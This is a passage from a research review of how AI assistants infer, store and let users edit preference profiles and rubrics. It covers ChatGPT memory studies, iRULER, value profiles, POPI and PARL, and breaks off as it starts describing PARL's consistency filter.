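One designer who was using the assistant to write code said it "seemed to always remember my first requirement." It kept changing the code to fit that requirement until the designer gave up and started in a completely new environment. An outdated stored preference could explain this, but the requirement may have been only in the conversation. A model reads earlier messages along with the latest one, so an old instruction can keep influencing it. Starting over solved the problem, which fits this explanation. Zhang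 and colleagues also note that some of the memories people described were not of the RAG type. If the requirement was in the conversation, editing the memory list would have changed nothing, and the designer had no easy way to tell where the requirement was coming from.

Participants wanted to know when a new memory replaced an old one, and to approve the change if the two conflicted. Some wanted to switch between identities, or use only part of their memory for a task. One complained that ChatGPT showed which memory it had updated but never which one it had used. The Sources list has since partly addressed this. Another participant doubted that deleting a memory on screen removed it from the company's database.

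These interviews show several ways a profile can fail its user, but not how common any of them is. The sample was small, and the participants were young, well educated and describing from memory systems that have since changed.

### Which inferences people accept

The participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* could react to specific statements about themselves. The researchers recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, of whom 15 used such assistants every day. Each session lasted about 90 minutes and had four stages:

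1. The participant uploaded an exported ChatGPT history to a tool called the Reflective Layer, which extracted facts from the messages and drew inferences from them. The inferences covered identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals.
2. The participant browsed the results, with links back to the original messages, and picked one inference from each category that stood out.
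3. The tool added the inference it had scored as most sensitive among those left in each category. The participant then rated all twelve for qualities such as accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness and comfort.
4. In an interview, the participant sketched who should have access to which kinds of inference.

The study collected 215 ratings, one short of the full set because the tool found too little about one person's relationships. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so the results don't show what ChatGPT itself stores or how accurate its memory is.

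People were more curious than upset. Average comfort was 3.97 out of 5, and participants rated 77 per cent of the inferences as accurate, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. In interviews, people who were surprised often objected less to the content of an inference than to not understanding how the system could have made it.

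Participants considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not useful for the system to know. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Another agreed with an inference about her planning habits but couldn't see how it would be useful to an assistant.

A further 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. For example, the tool attributed a detail in a pasted job description to the applicant, treated one person's single request as a regular habit, and inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for an "acting for business" class. In each case the text was in the history, so checking the inference against the text alone would not have exposed the mistake, and users had to explain why they had entered it.

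These proportions don't estimate how often an assistant gets people wrong, because participants and the tool deliberately selected striking or sensitive inferences. The accuracy ratings measure whether participants recognized themselves in the inferences. The study didn't test whether the inferences had predictive value, or whether participants would rate them as more accurate than inferences from a stranger's history.

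People's comfort with an inference depended on who would use it and for what purpose. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. The questions always paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't separate their effects. People were most willing to share inferences about their interests and least willing to share those about their relationships.

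Participants wanted to correct inferences, restrict their use, and have those that mattered for only one task expire afterwards. Some also wanted to approve each transfer to an outside company, or each action based on an inference.

The paper also proposes that users accept or reject each new inference before the assistant relies on it, with the supporting messages in view. Participants in the study had already used links to those messages to tell whether an inference came from a misread context or was made up. Reviewing every inference would take a lot of effort, though, and the paper leaves open how much of it people would do.

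In October 2026, ChatGPT's controls partly met these wishes. Users could correct the summary and discourage ChatGPT from mentioning a topic. OpenAI's help page does not describe a way to give a memory an expiry date or to approve an inference before ChatGPT uses it.

### Legal rights to see and correct a profile

European Union law gives people some control over such profiles, whatever a company chooses to offer. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to a copy of the personal data that an organisation processes about her. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding her own statement. Neither article mentions inferences, but the 2023 guidelines on access from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, count the results of personalisation among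 the data a person may see. Earlier guidelines on profiling, revised in 2018, apply the right of correction both to the data behind a profile and to the profile itself. They also show that this right is weaker for predictions. If a medical system places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease, the entry isn't inaccurate merely because he stays healthy, although he may add a statement to it. "Probably prefers brief answers" is a similar prediction, so a user could record her disagreement more easily than she could prove the entry wrong. Even if the record is corrected, the model may not follow it.

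### What an edit does to later replies

OpenAI's published evaluations don't answer that last question. They compare the memory systems of 2024, 2025 and 2026 on whether ChatGPT recalls relevant facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time, and OpenAI reports that the newest does better. One test checks whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The preferences OpenAI lists include instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again", which is close to an edit. But none of the evaluations it describes changes an existing memory and compares the replies before and after. The two interview studies didn't test edits either.

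A test of profile controls would need to check more than whether an assistant follows preferences, because the PairPref results showed that an assistant can store a correct preference and misapply it. A useful test would start with an inferred preference that visibly changes replies, such as one for brief answers. The researcher would send the same requests several times, since replies vary, then correct the summary and send them again in new chats. OpenAI says that memory updates can take time to spread, so a single check on the same day could miss a real effect. The researcher would also need to check whether the original preference had come back after the background process reread the old chats. Comparing the replies with those from an identical account without the correction would show whether any change came from the edit or from an update to the model.

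## iRULER: people writing and revising their own rubrics

ChatGPT and Gemini users can correct a profile that a model wrote about them, but the profile page doesn't show how a correction will affect a particular reply. iRULER (Bai et al., presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI 2026) lets people write the rubric themselves, apply it to a draft, and immediately see how the draft scores on each criterion. Its experiments provide evidence mainly about writing and editing rubrics, and much less about whether the finished rubrics describe the people who wrote them. They provide no evidence about whether the rubrics stay stable over time, since each person took part in only one session.

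### Scoring a draft

The user's draft appears on the left of the screen and the rubric appears on the right as a table. Each row is a criterion, each of the three to six columns is a level, and each cell describes a draft at that level. When the user asks for an assessment, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, picks one cell in each row. The program then combines the levels and weights into a score out of 100, using the formula given earlier.

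The user can click the chosen cell to see why the draft reached that level, or any other cell to see why it didn't reach that one. She can also ask how to reach a different level. The model is told to suggest the fewest edits needed to get there and gives a reason for each, and she accepts or rejects them one by one.

Bai and colleagues criticise other systems for giving plausible explanations that may not reflect how the model decided. Their own explanations may have the same problem, because the same model produces both the verdict and the reasons for it.

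### A rubric for rubrics

To write a rubric, the user opens a second screen with an empty table. She can fill it in herself or have the model recommend a criterion, write the level descriptions, or reword what she has. iRULER then scores her rubric the way it scores a draft, against a "rubric-of-rubrics" that Bai and colleagues put together from the literature on assessment. This rubric-of-rubrics has three criteria with four levels each.

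| Criterion | Weight | What the top level requires |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria alignment | 30 | Every criterion measures an essential learning outcome, and no piece of evidence fits under two criteria |
| Level distinction | 40 | The levels form a logical progression, and neighbouring levels are easy to tell apart |
| Descriptive language | 30 | The descriptions name specific, observable evidence and share the same grammatical structure |

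The first criterion should catch the kind of double counting described earlier, where a rubric lists both "gets to the point quickly" and "recommendation first". But all three criteria mostly concern how well someone has constructed the rubric. If one person wants the recommendation first and another wants it last, both of their rubrics could score 100, and the scores would stay the same if the two people swapped rubrics.

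The user can again click to see why her rubric got a level, why it didn't get another, and how to improve it. When she asks how to improve it, the model is told to revise the whole rubric comprehensively, and she can adopt the revision with one click. iRULER doesn't mark the individual changes, because Bai and colleagues wanted to keep the screen simple. The model is much freer to rewrite the user's criteria than her prose, although the criteria are supposed to be hers.

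### What the experiments found

Bai and colleagues compared iRULER with two simpler systems. One gave an overall score and a general comment. The other showed a rubric with a score for each criterion but no explanations. Both had a chat box where people could ask a model for changes.

In the writing experiment, 48 students (16 per system) revised short essays about part-time jobs or a smoking ban. Each student revised one essay without help, then two with the assigned system, then another without help. The experiment used a standard rubric for English learners, covering content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, so it tested the explanations and suggestions, not user-written criteria. In the rubric experiment, 36 people (12 per system) each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media adverts and one for student speeches.

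GPT-4.1 scored the results in two ways, either choosing a level for each criterion or giving a single overall score.

| | General comment | Rubric without explanations | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: points gained, scored by criterion | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Essays: points gained, single score | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Rubrics: final score, by criterion | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Rubrics: final score, single score | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.1 |

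Bai and colleagues report means and p-values but no standardised effect sizes, so the differences in points are the best guide to how large the effects were. iRULER did significantly better than the general comment on all four measures, and it beat the rubric without explanations on every measure except essays scored by criterion. For the user-written rubrics, its advantage was about six to eight points in total, but the differences on the three individual criteria were not significant.

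Some of iRULER's advantage in these comparisons may come from revising text to meet the same criteria used to score it. When an iRULER user asked how to reach a higher level, the revising model's prompt included the scoring rubric and the target level. The chat boxes in the other systems passed on only the text and the user's instruction. Another copy of the same model then scored the revised texts against the rubric. The single overall score has the same problem, because its prompt named the same criteria.

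The unaided essays avoid this problem because no model helped with them. Students who had used iRULER scored about 9.7 points higher on their second unaided essay than on their first, compared with a gain of 4.2 points for those who had received a general comment. This is reasonable evidence that the iRULER students learned something about writing to this rubric, at least within the hour.

People also found iRULER more helpful. On a scale from −3 to +3, students writing essays rated it 2.3, compared with 1.7 for the rubric without explanations and 1.5 for the general comment. In the rubric experiment, scores without explanations were rated lowest, at 1.1. But people's ratings of how much control they felt they had didn't differ significantly in either experiment. Bai and colleagues claim "significant gains in user agency" in their discussion, which these ratings of control don't support.

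### What the two experts checked

Two English tutors scored 96 of the 192 essays from the writing experiment, including 24 that both read, without knowing which system the students had used. Bai and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between the tutors and the criterion-based judge was 0.88 for the total score and lower for single criteria, ranging from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use.

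This is good support for the judge's total scores on these essays. On 640 essays from an existing collection, agreement with the experts' total scores was lower, at 0.68. Bai and colleagues report only how closely the tutors agreed with the judge, not the tutors' average scores for each system, so we can't tell directly whether the tutors also preferred the iRULER essays.

No expert checked the scores given to the user-written rubrics, because Bai and colleagues had trouble recruiting specialists in rubric design. The rubric experiment's main result therefore depends on one language model, which both helped write the rubrics and scored them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, warns that when models evaluate other models' evaluations, their judgements can become consistent with each other while moving further from human judgement.

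### Faults that appeared only in use

In a third study, six people wrote their own rubrics, applied them to drafts, and then edited the rubrics. They began with a social media advert and then chose their own kind of writing, including science fiction, paper abstracts and lateral thinking puzzles. They averaged 1.9 rounds of revision. Scores rose by 7.5 points for the rubrics and 10.5 for the writing, but the study had no comparison group, and the same model did the scoring.

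The participants' comments about their rubrics are more informative. One participant wrote a criterion called "organisation", noticed on applying it that the model was also correcting grammar under that heading, and decided to limit the criterion to structure. Rereading the rubric would probably not have revealed the problem, because the participant knew what "organisation" was supposed to mean. They had to see the criterion used on a draft to find out that the model was applying it differently.

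Another participant said that using a rubric immediately after writing it "helps me spot flaws in my rubric right away". A third used the sample text to check whether the judge was applying the rubric as intended. The rubric-of-rubrics revealed other faults without any draft. In the rubric experiment, one person noticed an overlap only after reading about it in an explanation. A model can find overlap from the wording, but it can't tell from the wording alone that an author means something narrower than she wrote.

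But going back and forth was tiring. The participant who liked spotting flaws right away complained that judging the rubric and the essay at the same time felt like "my brain was splitting in two".

A user who edits a rubric after seeing a score may be trying to correct the judge, and the edit may reflect little of the user's taste. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of 15 people using the evaluation tool EvalAssist, describes a user who added an instruction to review each summary independently of the others, apparently because they thought the judge was comparing them. If a later model didn't have this fault, the instruction would be unnecessary, and anyone who read it as a preference would misunderstand the user.

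*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a tool for scoring large sets of records. Attune lets users disagree with a score without rewording a criterion. They can record the score they would have given, and the tool tracks how closely its scores match theirs. With a personal rubric, this would show whether edits were bringing the judge closer to the rubric author's opinion, which neither the rubric-of-rubrics nor the overall score can show.

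### Criteria drift

People sometimes revise a rubric because their idea of a good output has changed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for checking language model outputs. In the main task, a model extracted up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

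They needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they worked out the criteria by marking outputs. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For instance, two people at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

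One practitioner said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another recommended that the tool make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. The iRULER participants revised their rubrics after trying them on a single text, so by that standard they may have fitted their criteria too closely to it.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because practitioners were adapting them to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare the practitioners to teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. The sessions were too short to test whether the criteria would eventually settle, since practitioners had at most 40 minutes with the tool.

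Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) looked for drift more systematically in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. Ten dietitians and mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used such services, wrote criteria for an assistant's answers, first from the request alone and then after reading three answers. Five language models did the same. Drift occurred here too, and the groups' criteria became more alike after they had seen the answers, because everyone began writing about features of those answers. But some criteria did not depend on the answers, such as the minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar that dietitians asked for before reading any.

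### Discovering a preference or acquiring one

On one reading of criteria drift, people already have preferences and the outputs help them put these into words. The participant who narrowed "organisation" to structure fits this reading well, since the intended meaning seems to have come first. An experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) also fits it well. As few as two of a person's choices predicted their preferences as well as instructions they had written. Ellis and Huang attribute this largely to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. If they are right, a first draft of a rubric will often poorly describe what its author already wants, and revision could improve it.

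People may instead form the preference while looking at the outputs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence from psychology that people often construct preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B but rate B higher. The two practitioners who relaxed their proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or may have lowered their standards to match what the model could do.

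The system's suggestions could influence users more than its outputs do. Eight of the nine EvalGen users were pleased that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. The model's suggestions may have been accurate, but six of the nine users asked for them before writing or grading anything, so we can't tell what they would have written on their own. One user was unhappy to get seven criteria, then deleted some and decided the rest covered everything. Attune also generates criteria before its users write any, and the eight specialists who tried it quickly trusted those criteria.

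Such suggestions influenced people in an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, with or without a model's suggested labels. People who saw suggestions adopted many of them, and this changed the overall distribution of labels. They were no faster but felt more confident. The model also looked more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues tested it against labels people had produced with its help. Similarly, a rubric full of a model's suggestions might score well with that model and feel right to its author, yet be weak evidence of what she wanted beforehand.

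Writing suggestions can change people's opinions as well as their text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and a survey afterwards found that these people's own opinions had shifted towards that side. The effect could be smaller in iRULER, because its assistant isn't set up to favour a side and a preference about style differs from an opinion about society. None of the iRULER studies measured this effect.

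Researchers could tell the two readings apart by having each participant choose between pairs of drafts, write and revise a rubric, and then choose again among the same pairs and some new ones. Suppose a participant's first rubric predicts 62 per cent of her earlier choices. If the revised rubric predicts 75 per cent of those choices, editing has uncovered a preference she already had. If it still predicts only 62 per cent of the earlier choices but 75 per cent of the later ones, her preferences have probably changed. If she contradicts herself whenever an early pair comes up twice, she may have had no settled preference.

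This wouldn't show what caused a change. To find the cause, the researchers could randomly assign some people to write without AI suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues did with labels, and show different sample drafts to different groups. The finished rubrics should resemble the suggestions and samples each group saw if the system is shaping people's criteria. If people are discovering their own preferences, the rubrics may use different words but should still predict each person's earlier choices.

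Having people rate some items twice also helps distinguish a general change in their standards from an improvement in the outputs. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate the same control ideas in two rounds and subtracted any change in those ratings from the scores they gave new ideas. Measuring changes over longer periods also requires repeated ratings like these.

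### Well-formed rubrics that misdescribe their authors

The iRULER studies didn't test the prediction half of faithfulness, because nobody used a finished rubric to predict its author's choices. Participants did rate whether the feedback seemed correct, which is related to recognising a rubric as one's own. Because people wrote these rubrics themselves, the results also don't show how well they would correct a rubric that a system had induced from their past writing.

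People's approval is weak evidence in any case. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI-written texts, and the researchers sometimes swapped the text a person had chosen for the one they had rejected. Of the 50, 39 noticed none of their four swaps. If people can accept a text they just rejected as their own choice, they might also approve a rewritten rubric that no longer matches what they meant. Ellis and Huang's participants also often misjudged whether their instructions or their choices conveyed their preferences more accurately.

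A careful edit may also fail to change the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a language model judge kept its original verdict in 68 to 83 per cent of cases after the researchers reversed a criterion's meaning. Bai and colleagues didn't check whether their judge changed its verdicts appropriately when users reworded a criterion.

The rubric-of-rubrics could make a rubric less faithful, because it gives higher scores to descriptions of observable evidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people said they valued in AI replies with how they rated actual replies. The average match was close to zero when the researchers measured those qualities with features of the text, but positive when they used other participants' impressions of the replies. A user who changes "feels warm" to "uses the reader's name and thanks them" would probably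 get a higher score for descriptive language, but the replies that meet her new criterion might not feel warm to her.

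## Value profiles: how much of a person's judgement a short text keeps

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested prediction, the half of faithfulness that the iRULER studies left out. They used value profiles instead of rubrics. A value profile is a short list of values, such as "profanity tolerance" or "discomfort with stereotyping", that might explain how a person rates things. The ratings concern topics on which reasonable people disagree, including hate speech and political questions. The researchers also tested whether predictions depend on the meaning of a profile's words.

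### Compressing ratings and predicting new ones

The method has three steps:

1. The researchers randomly split each person's ratings into two sets.
2. A language model called the encoder gets the first set and writes a list of values and beliefs the person may hold. Its prompt asks for general beliefs and allows speculation as long as the list is exhaustive.
3. A second model, the decoder, gets the list and an item from the second set, and assigns a probability to each possible rating.

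Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, on half of the people and tested it on the other half. They also trained decoders that received the ratings in the first set, the person's demographics, or nothing in place of the profile. The film and hotel study by Ramos and colleagues lacked a baseline like the decoder that received nothing.

They measured each decoder's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. The usable information in a description of a person is the drop in loss when the decoder receives it:

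usable information = loss with no information − loss with the description

Suppose the decoder's loss in predicting a person's ratings is 1.00 with no information about her, 0.80 with her past ratings and 0.85 with her profile. It then gives her actual ratings a typical probability of about 37, 45 and 43 per cent respectively. The past ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75 per cent of the gain. This percentage measures only usable information, meaning what this decoder can extract, and a better decoder might get more out of the same text.

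### What the profiles kept

The study used six datasets. The table gives results for the four large ones, with profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. There are up to 16 past ratings per person for DICES and up to 32 for the others.

| Dataset | Loss with no information | Gain from demographics | Gain from profile | Gain from past ratings | Share the profile kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
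| Hatespeech-Kumar (hate speech) | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES (toxicity in conversations) | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 0.852 | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

The other two datasets, Habermas-Likert (opinions in the UK) and PRISM (choices between chatbot replies), have fewer than 10,000 ratings each and gave unreliable results. On PRISM, the profile appeared to keep 220 per cent of the gain, which is probably noise. Unfortunately, PRISM is also the only one of the six datasets about chatbot replies.

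The figure of over 70 per cent is the share of the gain from past ratings that the profiles keep, not the share of a person's judgement. In the first three datasets, even the past ratings reduced the loss by only 14 to 16 per cent, and the profiles by 10 to 12 per cent. For hate speech, accuracy rose from 70.5 per cent with no information to 74.8 per cent with a profile. Some of the remaining error may come from the decoder, and some from people contradicting themselves. The study has no benchmark for how consistent people are with themselves, so we can't tell how much better any description could have done.

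For the 94 per cent result on ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in the dataset as a rater, instead of using real people. ValuePrism is a useful check because each of these "raters" has a correct description. Giving the decoder that description produced a gain of 0.358, more than 32 past ratings did. A short text can therefore be more informative than a long record of ratings if it identifies the value behind them, but a real person's ratings probably don't all follow from one value.

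The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the profiles. On hate speech, profiles written by the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 kept 18 per cent of the gain, while Gemini's kept 76 per cent. On DICES, predictions were worse with profiles from either Gemma model than with no profile. A user shown one of these profiles would have had no obvious way to tell that it worked poorly.

### Demographics and shared profiles

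Demographics added almost nothing for hate speech or toxicity. They did help on OpinionQA, where political ideology alone gave a gain of 0.091, which is unsurprising for a survey of political opinions. Demographics and profile together gave a gain of 0.158, as much as 32 past ratings. The two evidently contain partly different information, so a profile can leave out something predictive that a person could have stated in one word.

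Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones. They took 100 profiles at random, picked the eight that together best fitted everyone in the training group, and assigned each new person to whichever of the eight best predicted that person's first set of ratings. On DICES, the shared profiles kept 93 per cent of the gain, compared with 71 per cent for individual profiles. On OpinionQA they kept 77 per cent, slightly more than individual profiles, but on hate speech they kept only 46 per cent.

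For toxicity, a profile written from someone else's ratings often works better than a person's own. One likely reason is that the assignment step checks each shared profile against the person's ratings, while the encoder writes an individual profile without this check. Even an accurate profile may therefore fail to discriminate on such a topic.

### Whether predictions follow the meaning of the words

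A profile could predict ratings for reasons unrelated to what its words mean. For instance, the decoder might learn that Gemini tends to use a certain phrase when describing lenient raters, and treat the phrase as a signal regardless of its meaning. A user who edited that phrase would then get unexpected results.

To test for this, Sorensen and colleagues had the decoder predict ratings of the same item under 100 profiles, and picked the two profiles whose predictions differed most. They then asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. In one example, the item is choosing not to get a vaccine. One profile puts the collective good above individual needs, and the other includes a strong belief in individual liberty. The decoder's prediction was 92 per cent "moral" for the liberty profile and 94 per cent "immoral" for the collective-good profile, as common sense would suggest.

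Gemini matched profiles to predictions correctly in 80 to 96 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is good evidence that large differences in meaning change predictions in a sensible direction. It is weaker evidence about the effect of user edits, because the test used the most divergent pairs of whole profiles, and users would more often change a single line. Gemini is also a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the profiles, so it might find connections that a person wouldn't.

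Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder. They give three reasons for this: the encoder already worked well, leaving it alone should help the method carry over to other datasets, and without further training it should keep writing text that people can understand. They list training the encoder as future work.

### POPI: training the model that writes the profile

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, do train the profile writer. Their system starts with whatever is available about a user, such as four pairs of replies with the preferred one marked. A small Llama model drafts eight candidate summaries of the user's preferences. A second model, the generator, then receives each summary, and the summary earns a reward:

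reward = log σ(β · (Δ preferred − Δ rejected))

Δ is how much the summary raises the log-probability that the generator gives to a reply, compared with the original model without a summary. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. A summary gets a higher reward if it makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then makes the writer more likely to produce summaries like the best of the eight. This training increases much the same quantity that Sorensen and colleagues measured, the information about the user's choices that another model can use.

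The generator stays fixed while the writer learns. An optional second stage then trains the generator on the finished summaries with the same objective. The table shows how the summaries performed with an untrained generator. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the personalised reply a better fit for the user than an unpersonalised one.

| Test set | Win rate, untrained writer | Win rate, trained writer | Average tokens, before and after training |
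|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX (explanations at five levels) | 47% | 64% | 536 → 53 |
| Review (reviews of media) | 58% | 81% | 535 → 321 |
| Roleplay (open-ended dialogue) | 39% | 55% | 529 → 200 |

The summaries became shorter although the reward didn't penalise length. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because when Chen and colleagues told the untrained writer to be brief on ELIX, its win rate stayed at about 48 per cent. On AlignX, a more varied set of forum discussions, the gains were much smaller. With an untrained generator, two of the four AlignX test splits showed no clear improvement over having no summary.

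### Does optimised text keep its ordinary meaning?

The reward depends only on what the generator does with a summary, so a summary can score well even if a person would read it differently. Suppose the word "friendly" makes the generator write shorter replies. The writer could learn to put "friendly" in the profiles of people who like brevity. If one of them deleted the word because she doesn't care about friendliness, her replies would get longer.

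Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't rule out summaries tailored to one generator. To discourage odd text, they penalise the writer for moving too far from its original behaviour. They also found that 99.8 per cent of the tokens in the trained summaries were among the 50,000 most frequent English words. This check rules out gibberish, but it wouldn't detect a summary that used "friendly" to mean "short".

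Giving the summaries to other models is a more informative check, because those models had no chance to learn a private code. On ELIX, the trained summaries won 71 per cent of comparisons on average across eight other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, while untrained summaries won 56 per cent. On Roleplay, the trained summaries averaged only 53 per cent, and with Claude they did worse than no personalisation. The ELIX result is decent evidence that the words kept a meaning shared by language models. However, models trained on similar text may share interpretations that people don't, and Chen and colleagues report no test with human readers.

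In their experiment with alternating training, they used smaller models and trained the writer and generator in turns over several rounds, so that each kept adapting to the other. The summaries grew to about 2,050 tokens, nine times the length from two-stage training. On a scale where having no summary counts as 50 per cent, these summaries won 55 per cent of comparisons with the generator that had adapted to them, but only 17 per cent with the original generator. Such long summaries might confuse a small model whatever they mean, so the drop doesn't prove that the words had changed meaning, but it does show that a text can work for the model it was trained with and fail badly with another.

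The published examples are partly reassuring. ELIX's test users are personas, such as a child in elementary school. The untrained writer's summary for the child listed a preference for "formal and structured language", roughly the opposite of what a child needs. The trained writer's summary was shorter and more accurate, listing "child-centric language and simple definitions".

Other lines are harder to interpret. The trained summary for a preteen includes "Basic technical accuracy, but may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". A reader can't tell whether this means explanations should be accurate. In the reply generated from it, a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too hot, "to warm it back down". A model this small could easily make that mistake regardless of the summary, but a user who saw the line would want to correct it. Chen and colleagues suggest that users could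 review and edit the summaries, but didn't test what happens when someone does.

They also tried writing a new summary for each request, which raised the ELIX win rate only from 64 to 66 per cent. They take this to support their assumption that stable preferences account for most of the benefit. But an ELIX persona remains a child or an expert for every question, so the test set makes preferences stable across contexts by design.

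### Profiles from a values questionnaire

Another way to avoid a misleading inference is to ask people about their values directly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used answers from 959 people in the United States to the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each of its 57 items describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The items cover 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, including achievement, security and caring for others. Each respondent's profile shows how far their score for each value is above or below their own average.

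For each request, a language model rates the relevance of every value in the profile as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies that rating by the user's score for the value. The rating works like a scope condition, because a value rated 0 gets no weight for that request. Suppose a user scores +1.2 on achievement, +0.8 on caring and −0.6 on security, and asks whether to leave a steady job to look after a parent. If the relevance ratings are 0.5, 1 and 1, the products are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6. The prompt then tells the model to prioritise caring and achievement, which have the highest products, and to give security less weight.

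Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method with 152 of the profiles, chosen to be as different as possible, on invented dilemmas in which values conflict. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores (1 would mean the order matched perfectly) was 0.13 both without personalisation and with demographics, 0.29 with the whole profile in the prompt, and 0.37 with the selected values. Adding small trained components for the selected values raised it to 0.52.

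Most of the advantage over the whole profile may come from telling the model which relevant values matter less to the user, rather than from leaving out irrelevant ones. In a smaller comparison, removing the instruction about low-priority values reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as for the whole profile. Explicit statements of what someone doesn't care about seem useful here, as they were for film recommendations once the training data included dislikes.

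The method also had the most trouble matching replies to users who put status, power or achievement first, possibly because the models lean towards caring and cautious advice by default. Even with an accurate profile, such a user could get less suitable advice than other users do.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they don't try to predict users' choices, so their results can't be compared with the 70 per cent figure. In a check, 51 readers rated the selected values as only 0.19 points stronger on a six-point scale than in ordinary replies. Poole and Jahanbakhsh base their claim that values are stable on earlier psychological research and didn't retest it.

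### Whether people would recognise their profiles

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask people how well the profiles represented them. The wording of some profiles makes this a serious omission. One of the shared DICES profiles, which helped to predict people's ratings, includes "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity" and "General optimism or positivity". A person might well reject the first description even if it predicts her ratings, and accept the second because it is pleasant.

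Sorensen and colleagues point out that several values can explain the same ratings, and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. Someone who rates few comments as toxic may believe in free speech, be used to crude language, or have been rushing. These explanations have different implications for how an assistant should talk to her, and she is the best person to ask which is right.

The questionnaire study doesn't fill this gap. Its participants described their own values, so they should be more likely to recognise their profiles, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately avoided asking users whether replies reflected their values. They argue that people's answers would mix up the fit with other qualities of the reply. This concern is reasonable for replies but applies less to the profile itself. Researchers could show each person her own profile and a stranger's, without labels, and ask her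 to pick hers. Including the stranger's profile would test whether the profiles distinguish people from one another, which lines such as "Belief in the importance of context", from another of the shared profiles, probably don't.

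## PARL: learning rubrics from a person's past writing

In PARL, the system in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, a model reads texts a person has written, proposes criteria that describe them, and keeps only the criteria that the texts meet. Sorensen and colleagues had no such check and used an individual's value profile without first comparing it with the ratings it came from. PARL's training then rewards the model for criteria that separate the person's own writing from machine imitations of it.

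Qiu and colleagues built PARL in May 2026 to test personalised writing assistants. When an assistant drafts a film review for someone, that person has usually not written a review of the same film to compare it with, so a judge scores the draft against a rubric learned from their past writing. The experiments provide evidence about whether the rubrics are faithful to the user and stable over time, but not about editing, because no user saw a rubric.

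### Proposing and filtering criteria

The rubric generator is a small version of Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba. It receives up to ten of the person's latest texts and writes ten criteria. According to the prompt, each criterion should cover one feature, allow a clear yes or no, and distinguish this writer from others. Examples in the prompt include putting section headings in capitals and ending with "I will recommend this book to others".

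The consistency filter then decides which criteria to keep:

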